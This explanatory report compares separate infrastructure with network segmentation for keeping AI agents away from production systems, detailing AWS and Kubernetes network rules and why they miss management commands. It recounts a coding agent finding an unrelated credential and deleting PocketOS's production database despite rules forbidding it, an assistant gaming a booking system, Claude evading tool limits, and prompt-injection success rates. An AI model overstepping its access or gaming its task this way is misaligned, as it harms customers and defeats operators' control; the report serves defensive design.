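# Isolating AI agents from production: separate infrastructure compared with network segmentation inside one environment

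## Two ways to keep an agent away from production

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out with software tools. Companies use agents to write and test code, sort support tickets and maintain parts of their own computer systems. Much of this work takes place near production, the live systems and data on which customers or the company depend. An agent can damage production even when its task is elsewhere. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, in April 2026 while working in the company's staging environment, a copy of production used for testing.

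An organisation can keep its agents away from production by separation or segmentation. Separation gives the agents their own infrastructure, which may be a cloud account, a virtual network, a cluster of machines or all three. Segmentation leaves them in the same environment as production but divides that environment into zones, with rules about which traffic may pass between zones.

### What an agent does with a shell, tools and credentials

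The model inside an agent only produces text. According to the AWS post *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision*, the code around the model reads that text, determines whether to act on it, and acts with its own permissions. A company that wants to limit an agent therefore has to consider where this code runs and what it can access. A better model makes a bad action less likely, but it doesn't change what the code could do.

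Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding agent, built on Claude models, that works in a loop. The agent gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, it might run them, read the error messages, find the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The model receives the output of each step and uses it to choose the next. A single job can involve dozens of actions, and depending on the settings, a person may not have to approve each one.

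An agent's most general tool is the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Through the shell, an agent can run any command its user could, including database clients and the cloud provider's command-line tools. Many of these commands need a credential, a password, token or key that grants certain permissions. AWS points out that an agent on a laptop inherits the user's files, credentials and network access. According to Anthropic's hosting advice, an agent on a company's servers is a long-lived process with its own shell, working directory and files. It acts under whatever identity the company assigns to it.

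Some of an agent's actions are easy to reverse. For example, Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so a user can restore the original. It has no such copy for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments, which are the actions that matter for production. AWS rates acting as the riskiest part of an agent's work, above taking in information and reasoning about it, because a failure in acting reaches production systems through abilities the agent legitimately has.

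Companies have quickly expanded what agents can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service is now routine, though the company's engineers would have rejected the idea outright a year earlier. Anthropic also found that human approval was a weak check, because Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The company has since put most of its effort into limiting what an agent can reach.

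### Three sources of harm

An agent can do harm by mistake, even when nobody has attacked it. It may misread a situation or an ambiguous instruction and run a destructive command against the wrong target, even though the task did not call for that command.

An agent can also follow hostile text. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same form, so a sentence planted in a web page, an email or a project's README file can pass for an instruction. This is called prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Training reduces the risk considerably but does not eliminate it, and an attacker who can plant text in many places gets many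 attempts. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in 5–6% of cases.

The remaining source of harm is an agent that pursues its task through means nobody intended, which engineers call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they force a restart. Within months, in August 2026, the Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report of a real case, involving an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

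Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but a boundary around production has to withstand this kind of workaround.

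How strong the boundary must be depends on the source of the harm. A closed port will often stop a mistaken command. An agent that treats the closed port as an obstacle to its task will try something else, and so will an agent influenced by an attacker, who may know the company's systems better than the agent does. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. If that holds, a boundary that works mainly because the agent does not look for gaps will become less effective over time. A boundary that removes the means altogether avoids this weakness, because a credential that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whatever the cause.

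### Environments, accounts and networks

Software companies usually keep several copies of their systems: development, where programmers write and test code; staging, which resembles production closely enough to rehearse a release; and production, which serves customers. The names do not restrict access, so something technical has to keep the copies apart. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for the cloud host Railway, that a person knows "production" and "staging" are different even when the provider's API treats them alike, but an agent often does not know this or has it wrong.

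The largest unit of isolation that a cloud provider offers is the account, which holds resources and the permissions to use them. AWS calls it the foundational security boundary of its cloud. The nearest equivalents are subscriptions in Microsoft Azure and projects in Google Cloud. Within an account, a company can create virtual networks, each with its own private address space, routes and traffic rules, and divide them into subnets, which are smaller ranges of addresses. Kubernetes, software commonly used to manage containers, runs a group of machines as one system, called a cluster, and can divide the cluster into namespaces.

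Programs and administrators reach a database by different routes. When the company's web application looks up a customer, it opens a network connection to the database and sends a query. This traffic between programs crosses the virtual network from one private address to another, and network rules can allow or refuse it. When an administrator creates a database, enlarges its disk or deletes it, the command goes to the cloud provider's management interface, an API for creating, changing and deleting resources. The provider checks the credential sent with the command and makes the change itself, so the administrator's machine never connects to the database. Kubernetes has its own management interface for whatever runs in a cluster. An agent with a shell can take either route, using a database client to send queries or the provider's command-line tool to send management commands.

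### Design A and design B

Suppose a company has a coding agent and a customer database. The agent needs to read source code, install packages, run tests and submit its changes. It doesn't need access to the customer records.

Design A uses segmentation. The agent and the database share one account and one virtual network but sit in different subnets. Rules between the subnets let the company's web application reach the database and block the agent. The network's address range is 10.0.0.0/16. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all the addresses share, so this range covers the 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.0. The agent's subnet is 10.0.1.0/24, which covers the 256 addresses that begin with 10.0.1, and the database's subnet is 10.0.2.0/24.

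In design B, the agent has its own account, containing a separate virtual network and cluster. The database stays where it was. No private route connects the two networks unless the company builds one, and permissions in the agent's account give no rights over the production account unless someone grants them. This design combines all three kinds of separation. Intermediate arrangements, such as a second virtual network inside the production account, are fairly common, so the term "separate infrastructure" is vague unless someone specifies what is separate.

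Both designs differ from a sandbox, which isolates a program from the machine it runs on. Anthropic's advice on secure deployment describes sandboxes of several strengths. In the lightest, the operating system limits which files a program may read or write. A container gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and can still start quickly. Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

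A sandbox limits what the agent's code can do to the computer it runs on, while an environment boundary limits which other systems that computer can reach and what its credentials permit. The company could run its agent in an identical virtual machine in both designs, and in both the agent would be unable to touch the host's files. But if the virtual machine contained a key with permission to delete databases and could connect to the provider, the agent could use the key without escaping the sandbox.

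The two kinds of boundary overlap a little, because some sandboxes also filter network traffic. Anthropic's sandbox software, for example, sends connections through a proxy that allows only the domains on a list. The word "sandbox" can also cause confusion. AWS uses "sandbox account" for an entire account, typically disconnected from the company's other services, where developers can experiment. That is an environment boundary, and a program inside such an account may have no sandbox around it.

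### The claim that design B is stronger

Cloud engineers usually hold that design B protects production better, and AWS says so most firmly. Its *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* strongly recommends separate accounts for production, development and test because an account is a strong isolation boundary, and rates the risk of not having them as high. The example layout in AWS's *Basic organization* gives a single application separate accounts for production, testing and development.

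The argument depends largely on what access is allowed by default. cloudonaut's *Use multiple AWS accounts, but keep it simple*, from a practitioners' blog, lists the rules needed to separate development from production inside one account. Development servers may use only the development storage and accept traffic only from the development load balancer, the development database may accept traffic only from the development servers, and production needs the same rules. With two accounts, access between them is blocked by default. A forgotten rule in design A can leave a path open, while a forgotten grant in design B more often breaks something, which people notice. AWS adds that a misconfiguration or an attack in one account should not spread to workloads in the others.

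This is a good argument, but it applies to accounts that nobody has connected yet, and AWS makes it for workloads in general, without measurements. To be useful, a coding agent needs access to source code, packages, a model and somewhere to deliver its work, so the company will start adding connections to design B on the day it is built.

Advice about agents also varies more than advice about accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both isolation and segmentation, without ranking them. For agents in the cloud, Anthropic proposes a private subnet, firewall rules that block all outbound traffic except to a proxy, and minimal permissions. This is close to design A and does not require a separate account. AWS has published advice of both kinds. *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation of generative AI autonomous agents* places the agent's functions in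 a dedicated "Generative AI account", which is close to design B, while the AWS post on where agents should run relies on the customer's existing permissions and network segmentation.

The rest of this report tests the claim for design B on each connection and each kind of credential in turn, and against any documented incidents.

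## Network rules within one network and between separate networks

In design A, network rules alone keep the agent away from the customer database. The strength of this protection depends on how many rules must be misconfigured before the agent can connect, and on how often people misconfigure them. The most limited form of separation, a second virtual network in the same account, uses the same rules but has no route between the agent and the database by default.

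### Routes, security groups and access lists

Data crosses a network in packets, each marked with its source and destination addresses. A connection needs packets in both directions, so a rule that drops either the requests or the replies prevents the connection.

Each subnet has a route table, which lists where to send packets for each range of destination addresses. The table always contains a "local" entry for the network's whole range, so in design A every machine in 10.0.0.0/16 has a route to every other, including from the agent to the database. AWS's *Workloads OU*, a reference design for running an application in its own account, confirms that this is the default inside a virtual network and uses security groups to separate the application servers from the database. A subnet only gives the rules something to refer to and doesn't separate machines by itself.

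A company attaches security groups to individual machines. Each rule in a group gives a protocol, a range of ports and the source or destination it covers. A port is a number that identifies which program on a machine a connection is for. PostgreSQL databases normally use 5432, and encrypted web services use 443. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, the rules can allow traffic but cannot deny it, and AWS drops any traffic that no rule allows. A new group lets nothing in and everything out, so it starts as default deny for incoming traffic only. If a machine has several groups, AWS pools their rules, so adding a group can widen access but never narrow it. Security groups are also stateful, which means AWS tracks each connection it has allowed and lets the replies through without a separate rule.

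A network access list filters traffic entering or leaving a subnet, but not traffic between machines inside it. AWS's *Control subnet traffic with network access control lists* describes numbered rules that each allow or deny some traffic. AWS checks the rules from the lowest number up and applies the first one that matches. A final rule denies any traffic that no other rule matches. However, the list that AWS assigns to a new subnet allows all traffic in and out until someone changes or replaces it. Access lists are stateless, so replies need their own rule.

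These names and details are specific to AWS. Azure's network security groups and Google Cloud's firewall rules mix the two approaches. They are stateful, but their rules have an order of priority and can deny traffic.

### Three connections in design A

Suppose the agent's machine is 10.0.1.20 and the database is 10.0.2.15. The web application runs in a third subnet, 10.0.3.0/24. A fourth, 10.0.4.0/24, holds what the agent needs for its work, including a package store at 10.0.4.10. The company gives each kind of machine a security group, leaving out here any rules that do not affect the agent or the database:

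| Security group | Accepts connections from | May open connections to |
|---|---|---|
| agent | nothing | group "tools", port 443 |
| tools | group "agent", port 443 | – |
| web | the load balancer, port 443 | group "database", port 5432 |
| database | group "web", port 5432 | nothing |

It also writes access lists for two of the subnets. A Linux machine uses a temporary port from 32768 to 60999 for its own end of a connection, so replies arrive there.

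| Subnet and direction | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, outbound | 100 | deny everything to 10.0.2.0/24 |
| | 200 | allow everything to 10.0.0.0/16 |
| | * | deny the rest |
| Agent, inbound | 100 | allow ports 32768–60999 from 10.0.4.0/24 |
| | * | deny the rest |
| Database, inbound | 100 | allow port 5432 from 10.0.3.0/24 |
| | * | deny the rest |
| Database, outbound | 100 | allow ports 32768–60999 to 10.0.3.0/24 |
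| | * | deny the rest |

The other two subnets keep the default list. The agent's route table has the local entry and nothing else.

Any one of four controls would stop the agent from connecting to the database at 10.0.2.15 on port 5432. The agent's security group allows outbound traffic only to the tools group on port 443, so AWS drops the first packet. If the company had kept that group's default outbound rule, which allows all traffic, rule 100 in the agent subnet's network ACL would have blocked the packet. Without rule 100, the database subnet's network ACL would have blocked it, because that ACL accepts traffic only from 10.0.3.0/24 and the agent's address is 10.0.1.20. The database's security group would also have blocked it, because it accepts connections only from the web servers.

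Those four checks can fail together, though. If someone moves the database to a new subnet, 10.0.5.0/24, rule 100 no longer matches its address, so rule 200 lets the packet out. The new subnet has the default list, which lets the packet in. Two of the four checks are then gone, although nobody has edited a rule. Or if an engineer chasing a fault adds a rule numbered 50 that allows everything to 10.0.0.0/16, rule 100 stays in the list, where it may reassure an auditor, but it no longer blocks anything because rule 50 matches first.

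When the agent requests a package from the store, its security group allows the traffic to the tools group on port 443. At the edge of the subnet, the store's address, 10.0.4.10, does not match outbound rule 100 but does match rule 200, which lets the packet through. The local route carries it to the store, whose security group accepts traffic from the agent's group. The security groups allow the reply automatically, but the agent's access list does not track connections and passes the reply only because of inbound rule 100. Without that rule, the request would still reach the store, but the installation would hang.

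The agent tries to connect to 198.51.100.7, an address on the internet. Its security group has no rule for that address, its access list denies the traffic under the asterisk rule, and its route table has no route to the address.

However, AWS exempts a few of its own services from both kinds of rule. One is the DNS resolver, which turns names into addresses and needs a separate DNS firewall. Another is the instance metadata service, which gives a machine information about itself that can include short-lived credentials for the cloud account. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that a family of malware called Shai-Hulud looks for credentials there, and an agent with a shell can request them too. The company has to restrict the service through the machine's own settings because neither kind of rule applies to it.

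### Rules that follow the workload

*Hard-Earned Lessons in Access Control at Scale* (2025) describes how large companies separate development from production with fixed rules on addresses and ports, which become either brittle or too permissive as the companies maintain them. The moved database was a small example of this.

Security groups avoid part of the problem because a rule can name another group instead of an address range. The database then accepts connections from any machine in the web group, wherever the machines are and however many there are. But if the company routes traffic between the subnets through an inspection device, rules that name a group stop working, and the company has to use addresses again.

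Group membership still identifies a machine, not the program or person using it. Everything running on a web server can therefore connect to the database, including anything an agent manages to start there. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* warns that network segmentation does not verify the caller's identity, and advises companies to check it in the application as well.

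*Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) tested a finer rule in a small network of three virtual machines. An ordinary firewall blocked one user's direct connections to a server and allowed another user's. The researchers then tried seven ways to reach the server from the blocked user's position by going through the permitted user's machine. A firewall that judges each connection separately allows this, since both steps are permitted. The researchers' own system, NetZone, attaches each user's permitted scope to the traffic itself, and throughput fell to zero in all seven tests when it was in place. The test network was much smaller than a company's, but the result is directly relevant to design A, where the agent must be able to reach something. Identity rules of this kind would let the company distinguish the agent's traffic from other traffic on the same path, but they would not stop an agent that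 already holds an identity with access to the database.

### Network policies in Kubernetes

Many companies would build design A inside a Kubernetes cluster, with the agent in one namespace and the database in another. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which hold one or more containers each and have their own addresses. Unlike a security group, Kubernetes lets any pod connect to any other in the cluster, even across namespaces, until someone writes a network policy that restricts those connections.

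Kubernetes' *Network Policies* sets out the logic. A policy selects pods, usually by their labels, for incoming traffic, outgoing traffic or both. A pod that no policy selects for a given direction is open in that direction. Once at least one policy selects it, the pod may make or accept only the connections that some policy allows. Policies add up, so the order doesn't matter and a second policy can only allow more. A connection from pod *s* to pod *d* succeeds when both of these hold:

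- no outbound policy selects *s*, or at least one that does allows traffic to *d*;
- no inbound policy selects *d*, or at least one that does allows traffic from *s*.

To reproduce design A, the company would first give the agent's namespace a default-deny policy, which selects every pod and blocks all traffic in both directions. A second policy would allow outgoing connections to the package store and to the cluster's DNS service, which default deny also blocks. A third, in the production namespace, would select the database and allow only the web application to connect to it. If the company wrote only the third policy, the agent could not connect directly to the database but could connect to every other pod in production.

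Small slips in these files matter. The two fragments below state who may connect to a database, and they differ by one hyphen:

```yaml
# web pods in the shop namespace
- namespaceSelector: {matchLabels: {name: shop}}
  podSelector: {matchLabels: {role: web}}

# every pod in the shop namespace, and also
# web pods in the database's own namespace
- namespaceSelector: {matchLabels: {name: shop}}
- podSelector: {matchLabels: {role: web}}
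```

Both are valid, and Kubernetes accepts either without complaint.

A more basic problem is that Kubernetes stores network policies but relies on a network plugin to enforce them. If the plugin does not support policies, they have no effect. *Enabling Network Policy Enforcement in Service Meshes* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) reports that some plugins ignore policies and that the rest handle them in widely different ways. Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* states that the default plugin in its clusters up to Kubernetes 1.29 was Flannel, which did not support policies. A customer using that default could have written a correct default-deny policy and had no protection. The only sure check is to open a shell in the agent's pod and try to connect to the database.

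Even with a good plugin, the standard policies leave gaps that matter for agents. As of Kubernetes 1.36, they have no default for the whole cluster, so each new namespace starts open. They can't make a rule such as "agents never reach production" override other policies, and they don't log blocked connections. A pod created before the plugin has processed a new policy may start unprotected. The policies also may not restrict pods that use the host machine's network, because most plugins treat their traffic as coming from the host, and a pod always accepts connections from the host it runs on.

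### How often people get the rules wrong

The best measurements concern Kubernetes. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source applications from six organisations, all packaged as Helm charts, which are reusable packages of Kubernetes configuration. The researchers installed each application in an empty cluster and compared the ports it opened with those its files declared. They found 634 network misconfigurations, with at least one in 259 of the applications (90%).

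The most common finding, in 241 applications, was that no network policy was active, either because the chart had none or because it shipped with them disabled. Another 188 findings were ports that a container had open without declaring them. Undeclared ports undermine network policies because administrators often write their rules from the list of declared ports. Wikimedia has a tool that generates policies from that list.

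Misconfigurations were much more common in charts written for others to reuse. All 209 applications that two organisations packaged for reuse had a misconfiguration, compared with 18 of the 46 that Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency maintained for themselves. A company that assembles its production cluster from public charts should expect a rate like that of the reusable packages.

Bufalino and colleagues also tested whether policies work once enabled. They turned on the policies in the 101 charts that contained any, and in 18 of those charts other pods could still reach misconfigured ports. That is a better result than 90%, but it overstates how well the policies work, because some of the 101 charts had no misconfigured port to begin with. At the European Environment Agency, where all 19 applications had policies, eight had a misconfiguration and all eight still had a reachable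 port. Dynamic ports, which change at every start, explained part of this. Other cases involved strict policies written for pods on the host network, where they had no effect.

Existing tools would not have caught much of this. The researchers tried eleven security scanners, and only four flagged missing policies at all.

These figures describe software as shipped, not how companies run it. Several chart maintainers objected that each user should write policies for their own cluster, starting from "allow nothing". Some users surely do, but the evidence on how many is thin and old. In 2023 the security firm Wiz analysed more than 200,000 cloud accounts and found network policies in only 9% of clusters, according to The Stack's *public kubernetes api server numbers pass 1 million*. Farkiani and colleagues were still citing that number in 2025, though the share may well have risen since Wiz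 measured it.

*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) sorted 2,613 posts about misconfiguration on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Problems with images and network security made up 19.0% of the posts, behind access and privileges at 23.8%. These figures suggest that network rules are one source of trouble among several, but they are only a rough indication because the first category combines two subjects and a count of questions isn't an error rate.

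Outside Kubernetes, *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (Dube, 2026) reports a survey of 400 network security practitioners in the United States who had all experienced a failed segmentation project. On a 1-to-5 agreement scale, fear of causing outages scored highest as a reason for failure, at 4.2, but eleven other reasons scored between 3.8 and 4.1, and half of the respondents blamed nearly every reason. A smaller group of 34 respondents is more informative. They rejected most explanations related to management, and the leading causes for them were the manual work of keeping rules up to date and the fear of outages. Because everyone in the sample had seen a project fail, the survey cannot show how often projects fail.

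Fear of outages is a plausible reason why network rules become looser over time. People notice an overly strict rule the same day because it stops somebody's work, but they usually see no effect from an overly loose one. Agents add to the pressure to loosen rules because their connections are constantly blocked, and each block looks like a failed task that a wider rule would fix.

### What the rules achieve when they are right

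Segmentation is nevertheless good value. AWS charges nothing for security groups or access lists, and the rules can be as precise as one port between two groups of machines. They also barely slow traffic. One study reviewed in *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) found minimal delay and no lost packets. Farkiani and colleagues built a heavier scheme that wraps traffic between pods in an extra layer and checks an authorisation key, and even that added less than a millisecond of delay.

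The rules also limit the damage from an attack. In the paper on failed projects, Dube cites experiments in which simulated attacks stayed inside one segment instead of spreading across the company. In *How segmented is my network?*, Dube proposes a measure of how far a company has divided its network. For *n* machines, flatness, *F*, is the number of pairs that policy allows to communicate divided by the number of possible pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Segmentedness is 1 − *F*. On average, a machine can connect directly to (*n* − 1)*F* others. In a flat network of 201 machines, an intruder on any one of them can try the other 200. If the company allows only 5% of the pairs, that falls to an average of 10.

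A company can estimate *F* to within 0.1 either way, at 95% confidence, by testing 97 randomly chosen pairs, whatever the size of the network. The sample size is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96.04, rounded up.

This measure has two limits when applied to isolating agents from production. The only pair that matters in design A is the agent and the database, and a random sample of 97 pairs from the 20,100 in a network of 201 machines has about a 0.5% chance of including it. Testing that pair directly is far better. The measure also counts only direct connections, as Dube makes clear. Suppose that 200 of the machines can each reach the same package store and nothing else. Segmentedness is then about 0.99, which looks excellent, yet each of those 200 machines is two steps from every other. Whether anyone can take the second step depends on the store, as discussed in the section on shared services.

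### Moving the agent to a second network

If the company keeps the same account but moves the agent to a new virtual network with the range 10.1.0.0/16, the agent's route table has a local entry for that range but none for 10.0.0.0/16, which contains the database. Packets from the agent to the database then have no route, whatever the security groups allow.

A well-written security group in a shared network denies traffic by default, as separate networks do. A missing rule blocks traffic just as a missing route does. The two designs differ when someone allows too much. Companies often allow all internal traffic by accepting the range 10.0.0.0/8, which covers every address that begins with 10. If an engineer adds such a rule to the database's security group in design A, it removes one of the four barriers. That may have been the only barrier in place, since AWS's defaults leave the other three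 open. If the agent is in its own network, the same rule doesn't give it access, because its packets can't reach the database. The difference is greater in Kubernetes, which allows traffic by default.

AWS's advice is consistent with this but not emphatic. Its reference design recommends separate virtual networks for different workloads and subnets for the tiers of a single application. A coding agent and a customer database look more like two workloads than two tiers. But AWS's guidance on agents lists separate networks and security groups as alternative ways to build a trust zone, without ranking them. None of the studies above compares error rates between the two, so the case for a second network rests on how routing works, not on measured results.

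### Peering and its limits

The agent needs the package store, so the two networks can't stay unconnected. The usual way to link two virtual networks is peering. According to AWS's *How VPC peering connections work*, the owner of one network sends a request, and the owner of the other has seven days to accept it. Each owner then adds routes manually and adjusts security groups if necessary. Two networks are therefore unlikely to be peered by accident, but once they are, the routes determine how much isolation remains.

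The quick way is to add a route to each network's whole range. Then the agent has a path to 10.0.2.15 again, the careless 10.0.0.0/8 rule is dangerous again, and the second network has bought the company very little. The better way is to open the link to one subnet, as in the sample tables in AWS's *VPC peering configurations with specific routes*:

| Route table | Destination | Target |
|---|---|---|
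| Agent's network | 10.1.0.0/16 | local |
| | 10.0.4.0/24 | peering link |
| Tools subnet | 10.0.0.0/16 | local |
| | 10.1.0.0/16 | peering link |
| Database subnet | 10.0.0.0/16 | local |

The agent can reach the tools subnet and get replies, but no route exists between the agent and the database in either direction. Security groups still limit the agent to port 443 on the store. On AWS, their rules can reference a group across a peering link in the same region. If the company later deletes the link, AWS marks those rules as stale, but someone has to remove them.

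Peering is not transitive. If the agent's network is peered with a tools network, and the tools network is peered with production, the agent's packets cannot pass through the tools network to production. AWS's *VPC peering configurations with routes to an entire VPC* suggests this layout for a central repository that several networks use but that should not connect them. For design A, this would mean moving the package store out of production, which would remove the direct link between the agent and production. The agent's network also can't use production's internet gateway or its private line to the office, so it needs its own exits, which the company can give stricter rules. These restrictions apply only to packets, so a program in the tools network can still accept a request from the agent and send its own request to production without breaking them.

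Peering becomes laborious as networks multiply because every pair needs its own link. Connecting 5 networks to one another takes 10 links, and connecting 20 takes 190. A networking guide from the publisher Packt recommends a transit hub, such as AWS Transit Gateway, when a company needs traffic to pass through one network to reach another, which peering doesn't allow. Each network connects once, to the hub, and the hub's route tables determine which other networks it can reach. If all the networks share one table that lists every address range, the agent's network and production have a route to each other, perhaps because of a change somebody made for an unrelated project. To prevent this, the company has to give the agent's network its own route table that leaves production out.

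### Overlapping addresses and private endpoints

AWS also refuses to peer two networks whose IPv4 address ranges overlap, even if they overlap only in part or the company wants to use only the newer IPv6 addresses. If the company had given the new network 10.0.0.0/16 as well, a packet for 10.0.2.15 could be meant for either network. The overlap would prevent anyone from joining the agent's network to production by peering, which some engineers might welcome, but it would also block the link to the package store if the store stayed in production's network.

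Overlap can also cause trouble when a tools network is linked to two agent networks that share an address range with each other. AWS sends replies according to the route table and does not check which link the request came through, so a reply meant for one agent can go to the other's network. A company that plans to create many agent environments should give each its own range from the start, because changing ranges later is tedious.

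A private endpoint gives a single service an address inside the agent's own network, and the provider carries traffic from that address to the service. The agent's network needs no internet gateway and no route to the service's network, and the two networks' address ranges can overlap. The agent could reach its model or the package store this way. An endpoint opens access to one service and leaves the rest of the other network unreachable, whereas peering joins the networks and relies on rules to restrict access.

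An endpoint for one of AWS's own services, such as file storage, also has a policy that sets who may use it and for what. If the company does not write one, AWS attaches a default that allows full access to the service. In September 2026 data from thousands of its customers, Datadog found that only 19% used endpoint policies to restrict access to trusted accounts or networks, up from 13% a year earlier. The calculation includes some organisations that may have no endpoints, so the share among those that do is probably higher.

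### What the second network leaves in common

Separate networks in one account still share one set of permissions and one set of administrators. The person who requests a peering link can also accept it, so the two-step procedure doesn't require a second person's approval. A credential with rights over the account's networking is enough to create the link, add the routes and loosen the security group rules. AWS advises companies to let only specific identities change security groups, and this restriction matters much more when an agent has an identity in the account.

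Network rules also cover only one way to affect a database. AWS's reference design describes three layers of control for its Aurora database service: security groups determine which machines can open a connection, the database's own logins determine what a connected user can do, and the account's permissions determine who can manage the database, including who can delete it. The second network strengthens the first of these layers. A command to delete the database goes to the provider's management interface, so it doesn't need a route between the two networks.

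## Why network rules do not stop management commands

Suppose that every firewall rule in design A is correct, nobody ever loosens one, and no packet from the agent's machine at 10.0.1.20 can reach the database at 10.0.2.15. The agent's work includes creating and removing small test databases, so the company lets it connect to the cloud provider's management interface and gives it a credential. The engineer writing the permission is in a hurry and allows the agent to manage databases without specifying which ones.

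One day the agent mistakes the customer database for a leftover from a test and runs this command:

```
aws rds delete-db-instance \
  --db-instance-identifier customers \
  --skip-final-snapshot
```

RDS is AWS's managed database service. It requires either a name for a last copy of the data or an explicit instruction to skip the copy, and the agent has skipped it. The command then causes the following traffic:

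| Step | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent, 10.0.1.20 | DNS resolver | a request for the address of the RDS management interface |
| 2 | agent, 10.0.1.20 | management interface, port 443 | the deletion request, signed with the agent's credential |
| 3 | management interface | AWS's permission system | a check that this identity may delete this database |
| 4 | AWS's control systems | the database's host | the deletion itself |
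| 5 | management interface | agent, 10.0.1.20 | confirmation that deletion has begun |

No step sends a packet from 10.0.1.20 to 10.0.2.15, so the database is deleted even though the firewall works correctly. AWS also deletes the automated backups unless the request specifies that they be kept. Any manual copies remain.

Step 2 does pass one network rule, which lets the agent reach the management interface. If the company had kept the stricter version of design A, in which the agent has no route out of the network, the command would have failed. But RDS uses the same address in a region for all its operations, and the request is encrypted, so an ordinary firewall can't distinguish a command that creates a test database from one that deletes the customer database. If the agent needs to create test databases, the firewall has to allow both commands. Only the permission check in step 3 depends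 on who sent the command and which database it targets.

Besides deletion, a permission this broad would let the agent copy the customer database and share the copy with an account outside the company, unless the encryption settings prevented it. That would leak every customer record without the agent ever connecting to the database.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS lost its production database to a management command on 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day, is the most detailed account. PocketOS ran its software on Railway, a cloud host, and used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on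 Railway's servers.

The agent needed an API token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains for PocketOS's services and did not know it could do anything else. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the name of the delete operation and the volume's ID. Railway accepted the token and, in nine seconds by Crane's account, deleted the volume, which held the production database.

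As with RDS, a firewall would have been little help, because the agent sent its request to the one web address that Railway's API uses for all such operations, and the operation's name was inside the encrypted message. Written instructions did not help either. Crane reports that both Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own rules prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

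When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence about the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that the text may be shaped to please the user.

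Sources differ slightly on the date of the incident. Crane's post, dated Saturday, 25 April, places the deletion on the previous afternoon, Friday, 24 April, and calls 23 April the day before the deletion. Live Science and the AI Incident Database also give 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, implies 25 April by describing Sunday as the day after the incident.

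### What the token could do

Crane and Railway disagree about the token's permissions. Crane writes that Railway's tokens are not limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect has full control. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, lists four ways to authenticate. An account token covers everything its owner can access, in every workspace the owner belongs to. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or even one environment within it. The fourth way, OAuth, lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application. Crane's token was an account token, the broadest kind.

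Abdelwahab's list is more specific, so Crane was probably wrong that tokens could not be limited to an environment. Crane's complaint about operations is better supported. Abdelwahab describes three kinds of token that work in different places but allow the same operations there, and none is limited to managing domains. If the domains belonged to production, as customer-facing domains usually do, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the production volume.

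According to both accounts, Railway's page for creating tokens did not make the difference clear. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest choice gave the token more access than the work required.

### The outage and the recovery

On Saturday morning, the rental firms that use PocketOS had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which got the firms working again but without any bookings or new accounts from those three months. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

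Crane wrote the post 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. News reports often give this figure as the length of the outage, but customers were already running on the old backup by then, and the missing records took longer to come back. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. A mix-up caused part of the delay. Railway told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that a support engineer had believed someone was already working on the request.

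The data came back apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane had believed the backups were lost, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. So the data survived because Railway had a copy that neither PocketOS nor the agent could reach through the API.

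### How Railway and Cursor responded

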